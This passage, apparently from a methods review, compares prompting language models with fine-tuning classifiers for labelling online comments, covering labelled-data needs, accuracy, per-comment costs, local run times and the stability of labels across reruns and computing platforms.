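The strongest argument for prompting is that it requires no training data. A team can test a new category in an afternoon, while fine-tuning might require hundreds of examples of something that occurs in one comment in 30. If the team changes the codebook, it can edit the prompt and rerun it, whereas a fine-tuned classifier needs relabelled comments. Prompted models can also read a whole thread, but the Haiku results show that developers have to test whether this helps.

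Fine-tuning usually gives better scores than prompting where enough labels exist. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters clearly beat the same model given only instructions. Ren and colleagues cite a comparison on 16 text classification datasets in which smaller fine-tuned models beat prompted ones on most tasks. Neither comparison shows how well the best prompted models of late 2026 would do.

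Hilbig's 16,425 classifications cost about $71 with gpt-5.5 and $4 with gpt-5.4-nano, whose mean F1 was only 0.028 lower. At those rates, a million comments would cost roughly $4,300 or $240. Models that run on the researcher's own computer have no such fees, but a million comments would take the laptop in the benchmark about 40 days with Gemma 4 31B, or a week with the fastest model. Those times are acceptable for a single study but not for a busy comment section.

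Stability is a problem mainly with commercial services, which can change without notice, as Perspective did. Even without a known change, 2.4 percent of Haiku's labels differed when Yue and Vance ran the same comments in a later batch. Sonnet 5 was much less stable in one of Mamaev and colleagues' tests, where it checked claims for fake news in batches of 50. When it labelled one batch again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

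An open model can be saved and rerun like a fine-tuned classifier, so a researcher who wants a fixed version can still use prompting. Its labels may still vary between computing platforms. Gemma and Qwen reproduced about 99 percent of their labels on a second platform. A 1 percent difference hardly affects the count of insults that make up a tenth of the comments, but it could change a large part of the count for a category as rare as hate speech.
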